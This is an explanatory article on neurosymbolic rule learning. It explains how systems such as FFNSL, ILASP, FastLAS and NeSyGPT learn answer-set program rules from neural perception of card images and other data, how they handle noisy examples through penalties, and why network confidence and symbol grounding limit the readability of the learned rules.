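# Learning Readable Logic Rules from Noisy Neural Perception, and What the Readability Is Worth

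## What does it mean to learn logic rules from images?

Neurosymbolic rule learning is a family of machine-learning methods that combine a neural network with a program that searches for logical rules. The network turns raw data, such as a photograph, into a few discrete symbols. The program looks for rules that lead from those symbols to a decision and prints them in a notation people can read. Neural networks handle raw data well, but it is hard to tell from a trained network's numbers why it gave a certain output. Rule-learning programs produce short rules that a person can check, often from few examples, but those examples must be in logical form.

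*Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) describes the design as two functions, g and h. The perception function g maps one raw input to one symbol and is computed by a neural network, the perception module. The reasoning function h maps a sequence of symbols to a label and is computed by a set of logic rules. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the system outputs h(g(x₁), …, g(xₙ)). The phrase "learning rules from images" is therefore slightly loose, because the rule learner receives only the symbols that the perception module outputs.

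Most neurosymbolic systems start from rules that people have written and train a network to fit them. *FFNSL* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2021) presents the Feed-Forward Neural-Symbolic Learner, which instead starts from a network that can already recognise the symbols and learns the rules from its output. Other systems train the network and learn the rules at the same time.

### A card game and its program

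One of the FFNSL test tasks is a card game called Follow Suit Winner. In each trick, four players play one card each, and the highest card of the suit that player 1 played wins. The system receives images of the four cards and must output the winning player's number. In one trick from the paper, players 1 to 4 play the ten of hearts, the jack of hearts, the four of clubs and the eight of spades, and player 2 wins.

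The perception module has 52 outputs, one for each card in the deck, and the system takes whichever output has the highest score. It splits that card into a rank and a suit and adds the number of the player. The trick then becomes four lines of text:

```
card(1,10,h).  card(2,j,h).  card(3,4,c).  card(4,8,s).
```

With images of the ordinary deck, on which the network had trained, the rule learner returned a correct program of three rules. Apart from three redundant checks that a value is a suit, it amounts to this:

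```
winner(X) :- player(X), not p1(X).
p1(V1) :- player(V1), suit(1,V2), suit(V1,V3), V2 != V3.
p1(V1) :- player(V1), player(V2), suit(1,V3), suit(V2,V3),
          rank_higher(V2,V1).
```

`card(2,j,h)` is an atom, which is a predicate (`card`) applied to arguments. Arguments that begin with a capital letter are variables and can stand for anything of the right kind. An atom without variables that stands alone, like the four above, is a fact. In a rule, `:-` means "if". The atom to its left is the head, and everything to its right is the body, where commas mean "and". The head holds whenever the whole body holds. If two rules have the same head, either one can establish it.

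The `winner` rule therefore means that X wins if X is a player and `p1(X)` cannot be shown. The name `p1` is a placeholder unrelated to player 1, and a reader has to work out from the other two rules that it means "beaten". A player is beaten under the first `p1` rule if their suit differs from player 1's, and under the second if somebody holds a higher card of player 1's suit. The second rule doesn't need to check whether the beaten player followed suit, because anyone who didn't is already beaten under the first.

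In the example trick, players 3 and 4 are beaten because clubs and spades are not hearts. Player 1 is beaten because player 2's jack is a heart and outranks the ten. Neither rule yields `p1(2)`, so `winner(2)` follows.

The word `not` in the `winner` rule means negation as failure, which treats an atom as false when nothing proves it true. This keeps the rule short because it only has to list the ways of losing. New facts can also overturn old conclusions, which cannot happen in ordinary mathematical logic. Missing information counts as evidence too. If the fact for player 3's card were missing, neither `p1` rule could apply to player 3, and the program would declare player 3 a winner alongside player 2.

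Programs of this kind are answer-set programs, and their solutions are called answer sets. To test whether a set of facts is an answer set, assume that it holds, delete every rule with a `not` condition that the assumption contradicts, drop the remaining `not` conditions, and derive all that follows. If the derivation gives back exactly the assumed set, it is an answer set. The card program has one answer set for each trick. Others have several, or none. Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, give a program about tossed coins:

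```
heads(V1) :- coin(V1), not tails(V1).
tails(V1) :- coin(V1), not heads(V1).
```

With three coins it has eight answer sets, one for each way in which the coins can land.

### Inductive logic programming, and what people put into it

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that finds such rules from examples. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes a learner that receives background knowledge and examples, then searches a space of possible rule sets for one that explains the examples. The rule set it returns is called the hypothesis. A language bias fixes the space in advance by limiting which predicates a rule may use and how it may combine them.

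ILASP, the rule learner in the card experiments, defines examples in terms of answer sets. The example for the trick above consists of the four `card` facts, which apply only to that trick, and the requirement that player 2 is the winner and players 1, 3 and 4 are not. A hypothesis covers the example if the hypothesis, the background knowledge and those four facts together have at least one answer set that meets the requirement. ILASP returns the shortest hypothesis that covers every example, which leads to general rules, as the coins show. ILASP learned the two-line program from two recorded throws. A single throw would not have been enough, because a list of its three outcomes is shorter than the two rules and explains it just as well. When some examples may be wrong, each example has a penalty that applies to any hypothesis that does not cover it.

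The learner found only part of the card program for itself. People had written the background knowledge: the four suits, the thirteen ranks with the ace at the top, the four players, and definitions of `suit` and `rank_higher` in terms of the `card` facts. They had also written the language bias, which allowed rule bodies to compare suits and ranks, specified one auxiliary predicate, `p1`, and provided two templates for linking it to `winner`. One template made a player the winner if `p1` held of them, the other if it did not. The first line of the learned program is therefore a template with the names filled in. The search had more to do for the two `p1` rules. The language bias let any of the four players' suits serve as the reference, so the learner had to use the examples to pick out player 1's. In all, the language bias permitted 96 rules, and hence 2⁹⁶ possible hypotheses, about 8 ×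 10²⁸.

People supplied the rest of the setup too: the 52 cards used as symbols, the labelled card images that trained the network, and the winner of each example trick. This is typical of the field. *Efficient lifting of symmetry breaking constraints for complex combinatorial problems* (2022), which used ILASP to learn constraints, notes that somebody must define the language bias manually for each new program. Cropper and Dumančić report that ILP is commonly criticised for relying on hand-made background knowledge, and that both too much irrelevant knowledge and too little knowledge harm learning. For images, *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) adds that predefined predicates and specialised object detectors often prevent such systems from being used in open-ended settings. A learned rule set therefore partly reflects what its designers thought might matter.

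The term inductive logic programming (ILP) dates from 1991, when Stephen Muggleton's paper *Inductive logic programming* announced a new research area. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994) described it as the intersection of inductive learning and logic programming. Early applications, such as predicting the activity of drugs from their chemical structure, used facts already in symbolic form. Researchers linked rule learning with perception before the deep-learning boom. In *Autonomous learning for a cognitive agent using continuous models* (2004), Magee, Needham and colleagues used statistical methods to form symbols from sound and video, then gave the symbols to an ILP system called Progol. The journal version, *Protocols from perceptual observations* (2005), reports success at learning how table-top games are played. In 2010 Barbu, Narayanaswamy and Siskind presented a vision and robotics system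 that learned the rules of variants of tic-tac-toe and hexapawn from observed play. Researchers later turned to neural networks for perception. The earliest rule learner that Cunnington and colleagues list as using pre-trained networks for raw data is Evans and Grefenstette's, from 2018. FFNSL followed in 2021 and learns rules written as answer-set programs.

### Three places for an error to enter

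A system of this kind can go wrong at three points, and the remedies differ.

Somebody may record the wrong label. Suppose the four cards in the example trick are correct but the record wrongly names player 1 as the winner. The true rules of the game then fail to cover the example. Law and colleagues use "noise" in ILASP to mean mislabelled examples like this one.

An example can also be faulty when its label is right but the perception module supplies a wrong symbol during learning. If the module outputs the jack of spades for the jack of hearts, the example describes a trick that player 1 should win but names player 2 as the winner, so the true rules again fail to cover it. The rule learner cannot tell this case from a wrong label, which is why a method built for mislabelled examples can also be applied to misread images. Some misreadings do no harm. If the network had output the queen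 of hearts, player 2 would still have won and the example would have remained sound. In the card experiments the labels come from simulated games, so the faulty examples result from the network's errors. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it now receives.

The last possibility is that the network outputs a wrong symbol after learning has finished. Even if the three rules are perfect, the result will be that player 1 wins if the network outputs the nine of hearts for player 2's jack. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes such a case in a visual question-answering task, where the system answered "rubber" because its perception step had misidentified the material of a green cylinder. Inspecting the intermediate symbols exposed the mistake. This kind of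 error spoils one decision, but an error that gets into the rules during learning can spoil every later decision to which the faulty rule applies, even when the network reads those cards correctly.

To separate errors in the rules from errors in perception, Cunnington and colleagues score the learned rules twice. They first apply them to test tricks with the true ranks and suits filled in, so any mistake must come from the rules. Then they run the whole system on test images, and separately measure how often the network recognises the cards. A single accuracy figure for the whole system would not show which part caused the mistakes, and it could hide an error in one part that happened to cancel an error in the other.

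### Readable, faithful, grounded

Even when the system gets the winner right, one might want three different things from its rules, and people tend to use the word "interpretable" for all three.

Rules are readable if a person can follow them. Cunnington and colleagues approximate this by counting atoms, and treat a program with fewer atoms as more interpretable. The published card program has 17 if the inequality is counted. This measure is easy to compute but crude, because it doesn't account for names like `p1`, which slow a reader down more than several extra atoms would.

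Rules are faithful if the system uses them to get from the symbols to its decision. FFNSL's rules are faithful because a solver runs the same text that people read. To compare FFNSL with ordinary neural networks, the researchers fitted a decision tree to imitate each network's predictions and read rules off the tree. Rules obtained this way can be short and clear but unfaithful, because the network may compute its answer differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that rules extracted from a network often approximate its decision boundary without explaining its internal computation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against judging faithfulness by how convincing an explanation looks, and insist that claims of inherent interpretability be verified. Their definition of faithfulness covers a model's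 whole reasoning process, while the narrower one used for rule learners starts at the symbols. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that an explanation faithful to the symbolic computation does not by itself explain how the network produced its symbols.

A symbol is grounded if it refers to what its name describes. A rule set can be readable and faithful without having grounded symbols. Suppose the correct card program is paired with a perception module that outputs "spades" for every heart and "hearts" for every spade. The rules are as short as before, and the solver still runs them exactly as written. They also give the right winner for every trick, because they only check whether two suits are the same. The four names can be assigned to the four suits in 24 ways, and all 24 lead to the same winners, though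 only one names the suits correctly.

FFNSL is fairly safe from this swap because its network learned the suits from labelled cards. A network that learns its symbols only from the final labels lacks this protection. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that people tend to assume a symbol means what its name suggests, because in ordinary logic programming it does. Neither the rules nor the accuracy figures would reveal the swap to them. It would show only when the symbols were used differently, for instance if somebody added a rule that spades are trumps.

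## How does an answer-set rule learner cope with wrong examples?

In ILASP and its faster relative FastLAS, every example has a penalty, and a hypothesis may leave the example unexplained if it incurs that penalty. Neither system checks which examples are wrong, whether because of a bad label or a misread card.

### Examples with a price

In the notation that D'Asaro (2026) documents in *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial*, the card trick from the previous section could look like this:

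```
#pos(trick1@10,
     {winner(2)},
     {winner(1), winner(3), winner(4)},
     {card(1,10,h). card(2,j,h). card(3,4,c). card(4,8,s).}).
```

`trick1` is the example's identifier and 10 is its penalty. The first pair of braces contains the atoms that must hold, and the second contains those that must not. The last pair contains the context, which is the facts that apply only to this example. Atoms in neither of the first two pairs, such as `p1(3)`, may be true or false.

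Law, Russo and Broda added the penalties to ILASP's framework in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018). A penalty is a positive whole number or infinity, and a hypothesis must cover every example whose penalty is infinite. Each example has its own identifier, so if the same trick occurs twice, a hypothesis that fails on it incurs both penalties. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) still uses this scheme.

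The score of a hypothesis H is

score(H) = number of literals in H + sum of the penalties of the examples that H does not cover

where a literal is an atom with or without `not` in front of it. The learner returns a hypothesis with the lowest score in its search space, which is the set of all hypotheses that the language bias permits.

Suppose a hypothesis of 4 literals leaves two examples uncovered, with penalties of 81 and 12. It scores 4 + 81 + 12 = 97. A longer hypothesis of 12 literals covers the first example and misses only the second, so it scores 12 + 12 = 24 and wins, because the lower score is better. If the first penalty were 5 instead of 81, the short hypothesis would score 21 and win. The two hypotheses tie when that penalty is 8, because the longer one has 8 more literals.

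The calculation is the same whether the example with the penalty of 81 is right or wrong, so the learner adds the extra literals either way. They may describe a real exception to the rule if the example is right, but they describe a mistake if it is wrong. A single wrong example with this penalty can make the learner add up to 80 spurious literals. This matters for learning from images because the penalties there come from the network's confidence, which can be high even when its prediction is wrong.

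Correct examples offer some protection, since a spurious rule that contradicts them also incurs their penalties. The language bias has to provide the rest. The learner can't learn a rule that fits only the faulty trick if the search space contains no such rule, but a bias narrow enough to keep out spurious exceptions may also keep out real ones.

People also have to choose how large the penalties are relative to rule length. In one of the 2018 experiments, ILASP used video data to learn rules for when two people start or stop meeting. Only 22 of the 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments contained a change. Law and colleagues gave each of those 22 a penalty of 100. They expected that with a penalty of 1 for every example, ILASP would treat the 22 as noise and return no rules.

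### How ILASP searches

ILASP begins by listing every rule that the language bias permits. Even the 96 rules of the card task combine into far too many hypotheses to test one by one. Law (2021), in *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming*, describes how the recent versions, ILASP3 and ILASP4, get around this. They repeat four steps:

1. Find the hypothesis with the lowest score according to the constraints collected so far. At the start there are no constraints, so this is the empty hypothesis, with a score of 0.
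2. Look for an example that the hypothesis fails to cover and whose penalty is not yet in its score. If there is none, return the hypothesis and stop.
3. Work out which rules a hypothesis would need to contain, or leave out, in order to cover that example. Record this as a constraint.
4. Check which other examples need the same constraint, then return to step 1.

Law illustrates the constraints with a search space of six rules about one coin:

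```
heads.              tails.
heads :- tails.     tails :- heads.
heads :- not tails. tails :- not heads.
```

Suppose the only example requires `heads` to hold and `tails` not to. The empty hypothesis fails because `heads` can't be true without one of the three rules in the left column. ILASP therefore records the constraint that a hypothesis must contain at least one of these rules, which eliminates all eight hypotheses that contain none of them. The search can then propose the single fact `heads.`, which covers the example with one literal.

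If the example has a finite penalty, a hypothesis may break the constraint and have the penalty added to its score. Lower scores are better, so with a penalty of 5, `heads.` is preferred with a score of 1 over the empty hypothesis with a score of 5.

A hypothesis must satisfy a constraint of this kind to cover the example, but it may satisfy the constraint and still fail to cover the example, as the pair `heads.` and `tails.` does. Scores computed from the constraints can therefore be too low, but never too high. When step 2 finds no more penalties to add, the current hypothesis's score is exact, and no other hypothesis can have a lower one. ILASP can then stop without examining most of the search space.

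Step 4 is optional and is meant for noisy data. Suppose a hundred examples, each with a penalty of 1, all require the same five-literal rule. If ILASP counted their penalties one at a time, then for several rounds accepting the penalties would give a lower total than adding the rule. Applying the first constraint to all hundred at once makes the rule worthwhile immediately.

Law compared the running times of ILASP versions on a task with 5% of the labels wrong. ILASP2i, an older version, took 237 seconds with 60 examples and reached the 30-minute limit with 120. The faster of two ILASP4 variants took 6 seconds with 60 examples, 22 with 120, and 44 with 180. ILASP3 was slower than ILASP4 because it computes a constraint for each example that is both necessary and sufficient. ILASP4 computes shorter constraints but may have to return to the same example several times.

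The task in that test was to learn when a graph is Hamiltonian, meaning that some route along its edges visits every node once and returns to the start. A correct program, given here with simpler names, shows how much ILASP can express:

```
0 {chosen(A,B)} 1 :- edge(A,B).
visited(B) :- chosen(1,B).
visited(B) :- visited(A), chosen(A,B).
:- node(A), not visited(A).
:- chosen(A,B), chosen(A,C), B != C.
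```

The first line is a choice rule, which leaves open whether each edge belongs to the route. The third is recursive, because it defines `visited` in terms of itself. The last two lines are constraints, which have no head and rule out any answer set in which the route misses a node or leaves a node by two edges. A graph is Hamiltonian if the program has at least one answer set for it. ILASP can also learn weak constraints, which rank answer sets and so can represent a person's preferences.

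The full list of permitted rules remains a bottleneck, and the search fails on some problems for other reasons. *Efficient lifting of symmetry breaking constraints for complex combinatorial problems* reports that even the quicker kinds of constraint took too long to compute on a hard configuration problem, so it introduces a new method for step 3. A newer system, LASCO, solves the whole task with a single solver call. *Learning from Answer Sets via Single Shot Disjunctive ASP Encoding*, presented in January 2026, reports that LASCO outperforms every version of ILASP on many test problems.

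### How FastLAS searches

FastLAS (Law, Russo and colleagues, 2020) builds a small set of candidate rules from the examples instead of writing out the full list of possible rules.

In their conference slides, Law, Russo and colleagues (2020) use a task with three situations. When no facts are given, `q` must hold and `p` must not. When `r` is given with `t`, or with `u`, `p` must hold and `q` must not. Rule bodies may use `r` and `s` with or without `not`, and `t` and `u` only without it, which allows 72 rules.

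FastLAS starts with the most specific rules that give the required atoms:

```
p :- r, t, not s.
p :- r, u, not s.
q :- not s, not r.
```

The learner also works out the most specific rules that would give a forbidden atom, such as `p :- not r, not s.`, and keeps them as a boundary. It then looks for what the useful rules have in common and adds `p :- r, not s.`, which works in both situations where `p` must hold. Next, it drops conditions to lower each rule's score. `p :- r, not s.` can shrink to `p :- r.`, but not to `p :- not s.`, which would make `p` true when no facts are given. Only two of the 72 candidates remain, `q :- not r.` and `p :- r.`, and a solver picks the combination with the lowest score, which here includes both.

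A rule that gets a faulty example wrong may still belong to the best hypothesis, so FastLAS keeps several shortened versions of a rule when penalties are finite.

FastLAS is much faster than ILASP3. On a task of splitting sentences into phrases, with 500 examples, FastLAS took 4.5 seconds on average and ILASP3 took 1,051. On the video task, Law and colleagues could give ILASP3 only 3,370 rules to choose from, while FastLAS searched a space of more than 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) rules. FastLAS still finished in about half the time, 264 seconds against 523.

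In exchange, FastLAS can learn much less. It can't learn recursive rules or choice rules, and its first version could learn only predicates that appear directly in the examples. That version could not have learned the card program, where `p1` is the head of two learned rules and appears in the body of a third. *Scalable Non-observational Predicate Learning in ASP* (Law, Russo and colleagues, 2021) relaxed this restriction. Its example is a company that wants to assign clearance levels to staff and security levels to files, but has only a record of who may open what. For each entry in the record, the new algorithm lists the combinations of levels that would explain it, then looks for rules that fit at least one of those combinations. It could learn the two `p1` rules if a person supplied the `winner` rule as background knowledge.

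FastLAS also lets users replace the count of literals with their own penalty, provided that the penalty for a hypothesis is the sum of the penalties for its rules. Law and colleagues tried this on access-control data, where letting in the wrong person may be worse than keeping out the right one. With a penalty that encouraged general rules, the rules learned on one dataset accepted 99.1% of legitimate requests, up from 90.5%, but the share of accepted requests that were legitimate fell from 95.1% to 91.7%. D'Asaro warns that FastLAS has no default penalty. If the user forgets to define one, every rule has a penalty of zero and FastLAS does not favour short hypotheses.

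### The 2018 experiments

Law, Russo and Broda first tested ILASP3 on data with known amounts of noise. For the Hamiltonian task they generated between 20 and 200 random graphs of one to four nodes, half of them Hamiltonian, and flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels. They repeated each experiment 50 times and tested the learned programs on 1,000 further graphs. With enough examples, average accuracy was well over 90% even when 20% of the labels were wrong. Accuracy was lower with few examples because the learner was more likely to fit the noise or treat correct examples as noise.

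In a similar experiment, ILASP3 learned a traveller's preferences from pairs of journeys, some of them ranked the wrong way. Accuracy was again above 90% with 20% noise, hardly different from the result with 5%. The researchers wondered whether accuracy stayed high because the search space was so narrow that it contained only good hypotheses. To check, they raised the noise to 40%, and accuracy dropped to just under 80%.

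On real data, ILASP3 was compared with systems that do not guarantee the lowest score. The usual measure was F1, which combines the share of a system's detections that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. On the video task, ILASP3 reached an F1 of 0.842, compared with 0.792 for OLED, but it took 576 seconds while OLED took 107. ILASP3 also beat Inspire on all ten versions of the sentence-splitting task.

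In a survey where 60 people compared ten cars, ILASP3 predicted 88% of the withheld answers, and the best of three other methods predicted 83%. Law and colleagues point out that this test was too easy because the remaining answers often imply the withheld one. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. When they withheld every comparison involving one car, ILASP3 still predicted 86% of the withheld answers.

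In the last comparison, Law and colleagues tested a claim by Evans and Grefenstette that ILP systems could not learn the intended rule from data with any wrong labels. Evans and Grefenstette's system, ∂ILP, learns rules by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Law and colleagues ran ILASP3 on five of the six synthetic datasets from the ∂ILP paper and took the ∂ILP results from that paper. With up to 40% of the labels wrong, the two systems had similar errors on most tasks, which refutes the claim.

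When more than 50% of the labels were wrong, ILASP3's error approached 100% on some tasks, while on one of them ∂ILP's error stayed below 20% even with 90% of the labels wrong. Law and colleagues argue that ILASP3 behaved correctly, because when most labels are wrong, most examples fit the opposite of the intended rule. On the "less than" task, for example, ILASP3 learned "greater than or equal to". They suspect that ∂ILP's language bias prevented it from expressing the opposite rules. If so, its low error shows how much a language bias can limit the effect of noise, but is little evidence about the learning method.

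The wrong labels in these synthetic tests were random. Random errors rarely follow a pattern, so a short rule can seldom explain many of them. A network that always mistakes one card for another produces consistent errors, and their penalties add up in favour of the same false rule.

### What the guarantee covers

Law proves that ILASP, given enough time and memory, always returns a hypothesis with the lowest score in the given search space, provided that some hypothesis in that space covers all the examples with infinite penalties. FastLAS has the same guarantee for the narrower tasks it accepts. The score depends on the given examples, penalties and background knowledge, so the rules with the lowest score can still be false.

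The experiments show that an optimal hypothesis can be inaccurate. On the "less than" task with mostly wrong labels, the optimal hypothesis was the opposite of the truth. On the video task in the 2020 comparison, FastLAS and ILASP3 both returned optimal hypotheses, but FastLAS reached an F1 of 0.907 and ILASP3 reached 0.837, because the better rules lay outside ILASP3's smaller search space. A task can also have several optimal hypotheses. On the sentence-splitting task, FastLAS and ILASP3 found different ones, with slightly different accuracy on new sentences.

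Law, Russo and Broda write that an optimal hypothesis does not necessarily do better on unseen data than other hypotheses. They expect it to be more likely to be correct if the scoring function is "reasonable", but leave defining that term to future work. However, their results against Inspire, which uses the same scoring function but may not find the minimum score, suggest that finding it helps in practice.

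### Rules with probabilities

ILASP and FastLAS return rules without probabilities. DisPLAS, which Law, Tait and Russo introduced in 2025, extends FastLAS to rules such as "under these conditions, this failure has a probability of 0.7". It picks each probability from a fixed list, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If several rules apply to the same event, DisPLAS uses the highest probability.

DisPLAS looks for the hypothesis that is most probable given the data. Amblard, Groll and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning*, give the quantity it maximises as a product of three parts:

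- for each case where the event happened, the probability that the hypothesis gave it;
- for each case where it didn't happen, one minus that probability;
- for each rule h in the hypothesis, s(h) / (1 − s(h)), where s(h) is the probability assigned to the rule before seeing any data.

The negative logarithm of this product is a sum of terms for rules and terms for examples. This is the same form as the ordinary score, but each example's term now grows with how badly the hypothesis predicted it. Penalties serve as weights on the examples.

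Amblard and colleagues tested DisPLAS on failures in a plant that makes ethylene oxide, a flammable gas. Detailed records of real accidents were not available, so they ran each failure 125 times in an industrial simulator. DisPLAS learned from the simulated sensor readings, with no neural network involved. In the main test, it had to use readings taken six seconds after the fault began to tell apart six failures that no single sensor reveals directly, such as a leak before the compressor. They set the penalty for misclassifying a run at 100 for runs with a failure and 225 for normal runs, to discourage rules that react to small deviations.

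The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run with a given failure than to one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test | DisPLAS | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Six failures, main sensors | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Ten failures, main sensors | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Six failures, two sensors | 0.90 | 0.89 |
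| Six failures, all 25 variables | 0.94 | 0.97 |

DisPLAS was slightly ahead when it had the sensors a real plant would have, but behind three methods that combine many decision trees when it had everything in the simulation. It learned one or two short rules per failure, each with about three conditions. Learning usually took five to ten minutes, but the largest task took two hours. More data did not help, as the AUC fell from 0.93 with 10 runs per failure to 0.87 with 125.

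In a separate task, DisPLAS learned how each failure affects conditions further along the plant. Amblard and colleagues found some of these rules obvious, some informative and some misleading. The failure-detection rules also vary in plausibility. One, learned from readings at 20 seconds, attributes a drop of at least 3 bar in the compressor's outlet pressure to missing ethylene, which an engineer could check against the chemistry. Another gives a probability of 1 that a cooling-water valve is stuck closed whenever a certain temperature is between 165 and 166 °C. That one-degree range probably reflects how the simulator produced the fault and is unlikely to hold in a real plant.

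## How do a network's predictions become examples for the rule learner?

In the chemical-plant tests, people set the penalties by hand. FFNSL instead computes each example's penalty from the network's confidence, so a hypothesis that does not fit an example receives a smaller penalty when the network was less confident in its prediction.

### From four images to one example

For one trick of the card game, the conversion that Cunnington and colleagues describe has five steps:

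1. For each image, FFNSL takes the highest-scoring card and treats its score, a number between 0 and 1, as the network's confidence.
2. It writes the card as a fact, such as `card(2,j,h)`.
3. It finds the lowest of the four confidences.
4. It multiplies this number by 100, rounds down and adds 1, because the rule learner needs a positive whole number. The result is the penalty.
5. It adds the recorded winner as the result that the rules must give.

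The formula for n images with confidences c₁ to cₙ is

penalty = ⌊100 × min(c₁, …, cₙ)⌋ + 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. In the paper's example, the confidences for the ten of hearts, jack of hearts, four of clubs and eight of spades are 0.95, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.94. The lowest is 0.80, so the penalty is 81.

The four lists of 52 scores have been reduced to four facts and one number, so the rule learner receives no information about which card was doubtful (the four of clubs) or what else it might have been. The penalty is 81 whatever the network's second choice was, even though that choice affects how much the doubt matters. If it was the four of spades, the doubt is harmless because player 3 loses either way. If it was the queen of hearts, player 3 would win, which contradicts the record and is a reason to trust the first choice. FFNSL also can't switch to the second choice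 when only that one fits the recorded winner, although some systems that train without symbol labels use the final label in this way.

The minimum comes from fuzzy logic, where it is a standard way to combine degrees of truth with "and". The obvious alternative is to multiply the confidences, which for this trick would give about 0.66 and a penalty of 66. If the confidences are accurate and the errors independent, the product is the probability that all four cards are right, while the minimum is only an upper limit on it. The gap grows with the number of images. In another FFNSL task, the system learns what makes a Sudoku grid valid, and a full grid has 81 digits. If the network is 99% confident of each digit, the minimum gives a penalty of 100, although the probability that the whole grid is right is only 44%. The minimum also gives the same penalty to a trick with one card at 0.80 and three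 near 1 as to a trick with four cards at 0.80.

The product treats the errors on four cards as independent, but if the network misreads one card from an unfamiliar deck, it is likely to misread the others too. The product also treats every misreading as equally damaging, which is false in a game where most cards lose anyway.

### Confidence that means little

Both formulas depend on the confidences being accurate. Most classifiers compute them with the softmax function, which turns raw scores l₁ to lₖ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

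softmax(l)ᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / (exp(l₁) + … + exp(lₖ))

Suppose the network gives one card a raw score of 10 and each of the other 51 a score of 3. The exponential turns the difference of 7 into a ratio of about 1,100 to 1, and the first card gets a confidence of 0.96. The calculation only compares the cards with one another, so the confidence can be high even if the image looks like none of them. Cunnington and colleagues also blame the usual training objective, which aims to reduce wrong predictions but does little to make the network's confidence reliably reflect uncertainty.

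One attempted remedy, EDL-GEN, builds on evidential deep learning. An evidential network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The narrower this distribution is, the stronger the evidence for the network's prediction. EDL-GEN also treats each card as a separate yes-or-no question, so the answer can be "no" for all 52. During training, a second network generates images unlike the real ones, and EDL-GEN learns from them to recognize unfamiliar input.

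The researchers trained both kinds of network on an ordinary deck and tested them on a Captain America deck. The softmax network recognised only 7% of the cards, but 96% of its predictions had a confidence of at least 0.95. EDL-GEN was similarly inaccurate, but only 10% of its predictions were that confident. EDL-GEN's confidence was also more spread out on the ordinary deck, where its predictions were nearly always right.

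A trick in which every card has a confidence of at least 0.95 gets a penalty of at least 96. Most softmax examples from the Captain America deck would therefore have penalties close to the maximum, whether they were right or wrong. In the card experiments, softmax penalties worked no better than giving every example a penalty of 10.

### A vision-language model as the perception module

Training a network for FFNSL usually requires someone to label many images. *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2024) reduces this work with a system called NeSyGPT. Its perception module is BLIP, a vision-language model that writes answers to questions about images. BLIP had already been trained on large collections of images with text, so it needs only a little fine-tuning (further training) on the images of a particular task.

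For the card game, the questions are "which rank is this?" and "which suit is this?". A lookup table turns the label "Jack of Hearts" into the answers "Jack" and "Hearts" for fine-tuning. BLIP then answers both questions about every card in a trick, and its answers become the same `card` facts as in FFNSL, from which ILASP or FastLAS learns the rules.

Because BLIP writes free text, it can give an answer that is not a valid rank or suit. NeSyGPT replaces such an answer with the valid one that has the smallest Levenshtein distance, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions or changes needed to turn one string into the other. For example, "Heart" becomes "Hearts" after one insertion. The method compares only spelling. If BLIP wrote "seven" and the valid ranks were 2 to 10, Jack, Queen, King and Ace, the closest match would be "Queen", at a distance of 3, and the rule learner would receive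 a queen without any indication of the error.

NeSyGPT also does not use BLIP's confidence. Every example has a penalty of 10, or 1 in the task with the most examples. The researchers chose these values to balance the examples against the length of the rules.

The experiments covered four kinds of task. In the arithmetic tasks, the system had to learn either to add two handwritten digits or to apply a rule called E9P, which gives the second digit if the first is even and the second digit plus nine otherwise. The card game had four or ten players. In the plant task, the system had to decide whether it could choose at most two diseases so that every field in a collection had at least one of them, which requires choice rules and constraints. In CLEVR-Hans, it had to classify scenes of up to ten objects by the objects' size, colour, material and shape.

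| Task | Labelled images for fine-tuning | Images read correctly | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits | 100 | 92.2% | 84.9% |
| E9P | 100 | 92.2% | 90.0% |
| Card game, four players | 52 | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Card game, ten players | 52 | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| CLEVR-Hans | 9,000 | 41.0% | 86.3% |
| CLEVR-Hans | 70,000 | 93.4% | 98.5% |

The rule learner found the correct card rules from ten tricks, even when BLIP had been fine-tuned on only one image of each card. For the plant task, 380 labelled images and 100 examples were enough, although BLIP misread about 12% of the plants.

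The table also shows that misreadings affect some tasks more than others. In the addition task, both digits have to be right, and 92.16% squared is 84.9%, the accuracy of the whole system. With ten cards, the same calculation gives only an 84% chance of reading them all correctly, yet the system identified the right winner 99.7% of the time. Multiplying the confidences would therefore give a good estimate of the reliability of a sum but greatly underestimate that of a ten-card trick.

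With 9,000 CLEVR-Hans images, the rules on their own were, oddly, less accurate (83%) than the whole system (86%). BLIP may have made the same mistakes during learning and testing, and the learned rules may have partly compensated for them. If so, the rules fit BLIP's output better than they fit the actual scenes.

The baselines received the same total number of labels. On the hardest card task, with ten players and Captain America cards on a background of ordinary ones, FFNSL came second but needed more labels for its network. GPT-4, given BLIP's readings and asked to write the rules as a program, did well with four players and failed with ten. It found the rule for addition but not for E9P, perhaps because few programs in its training data resemble E9P. On CLEVR-Hans with 250 examples, the gradient-based rule learner αILP reached 49.9% with 9,000 images and 95.1% with 70,000, compared with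 NeSyGPT's 86.3% and 98.5%.

GPT-4 was more useful for preparing the data, though it needed supervision. When it wrote the questions for BLIP, accuracy on the card game barely changed. In one of five runs on digits, however, it asked whether the digit was even and whether it was greater than 5. Those questions cannot identify a digit, and average accuracy on addition fell from 85% to 70%. When GPT-4 wrote the code that turns answers into examples, accuracy on the four-player card game dropped to 29%, in part because it wrote `jack` where the background knowledge used `j`.

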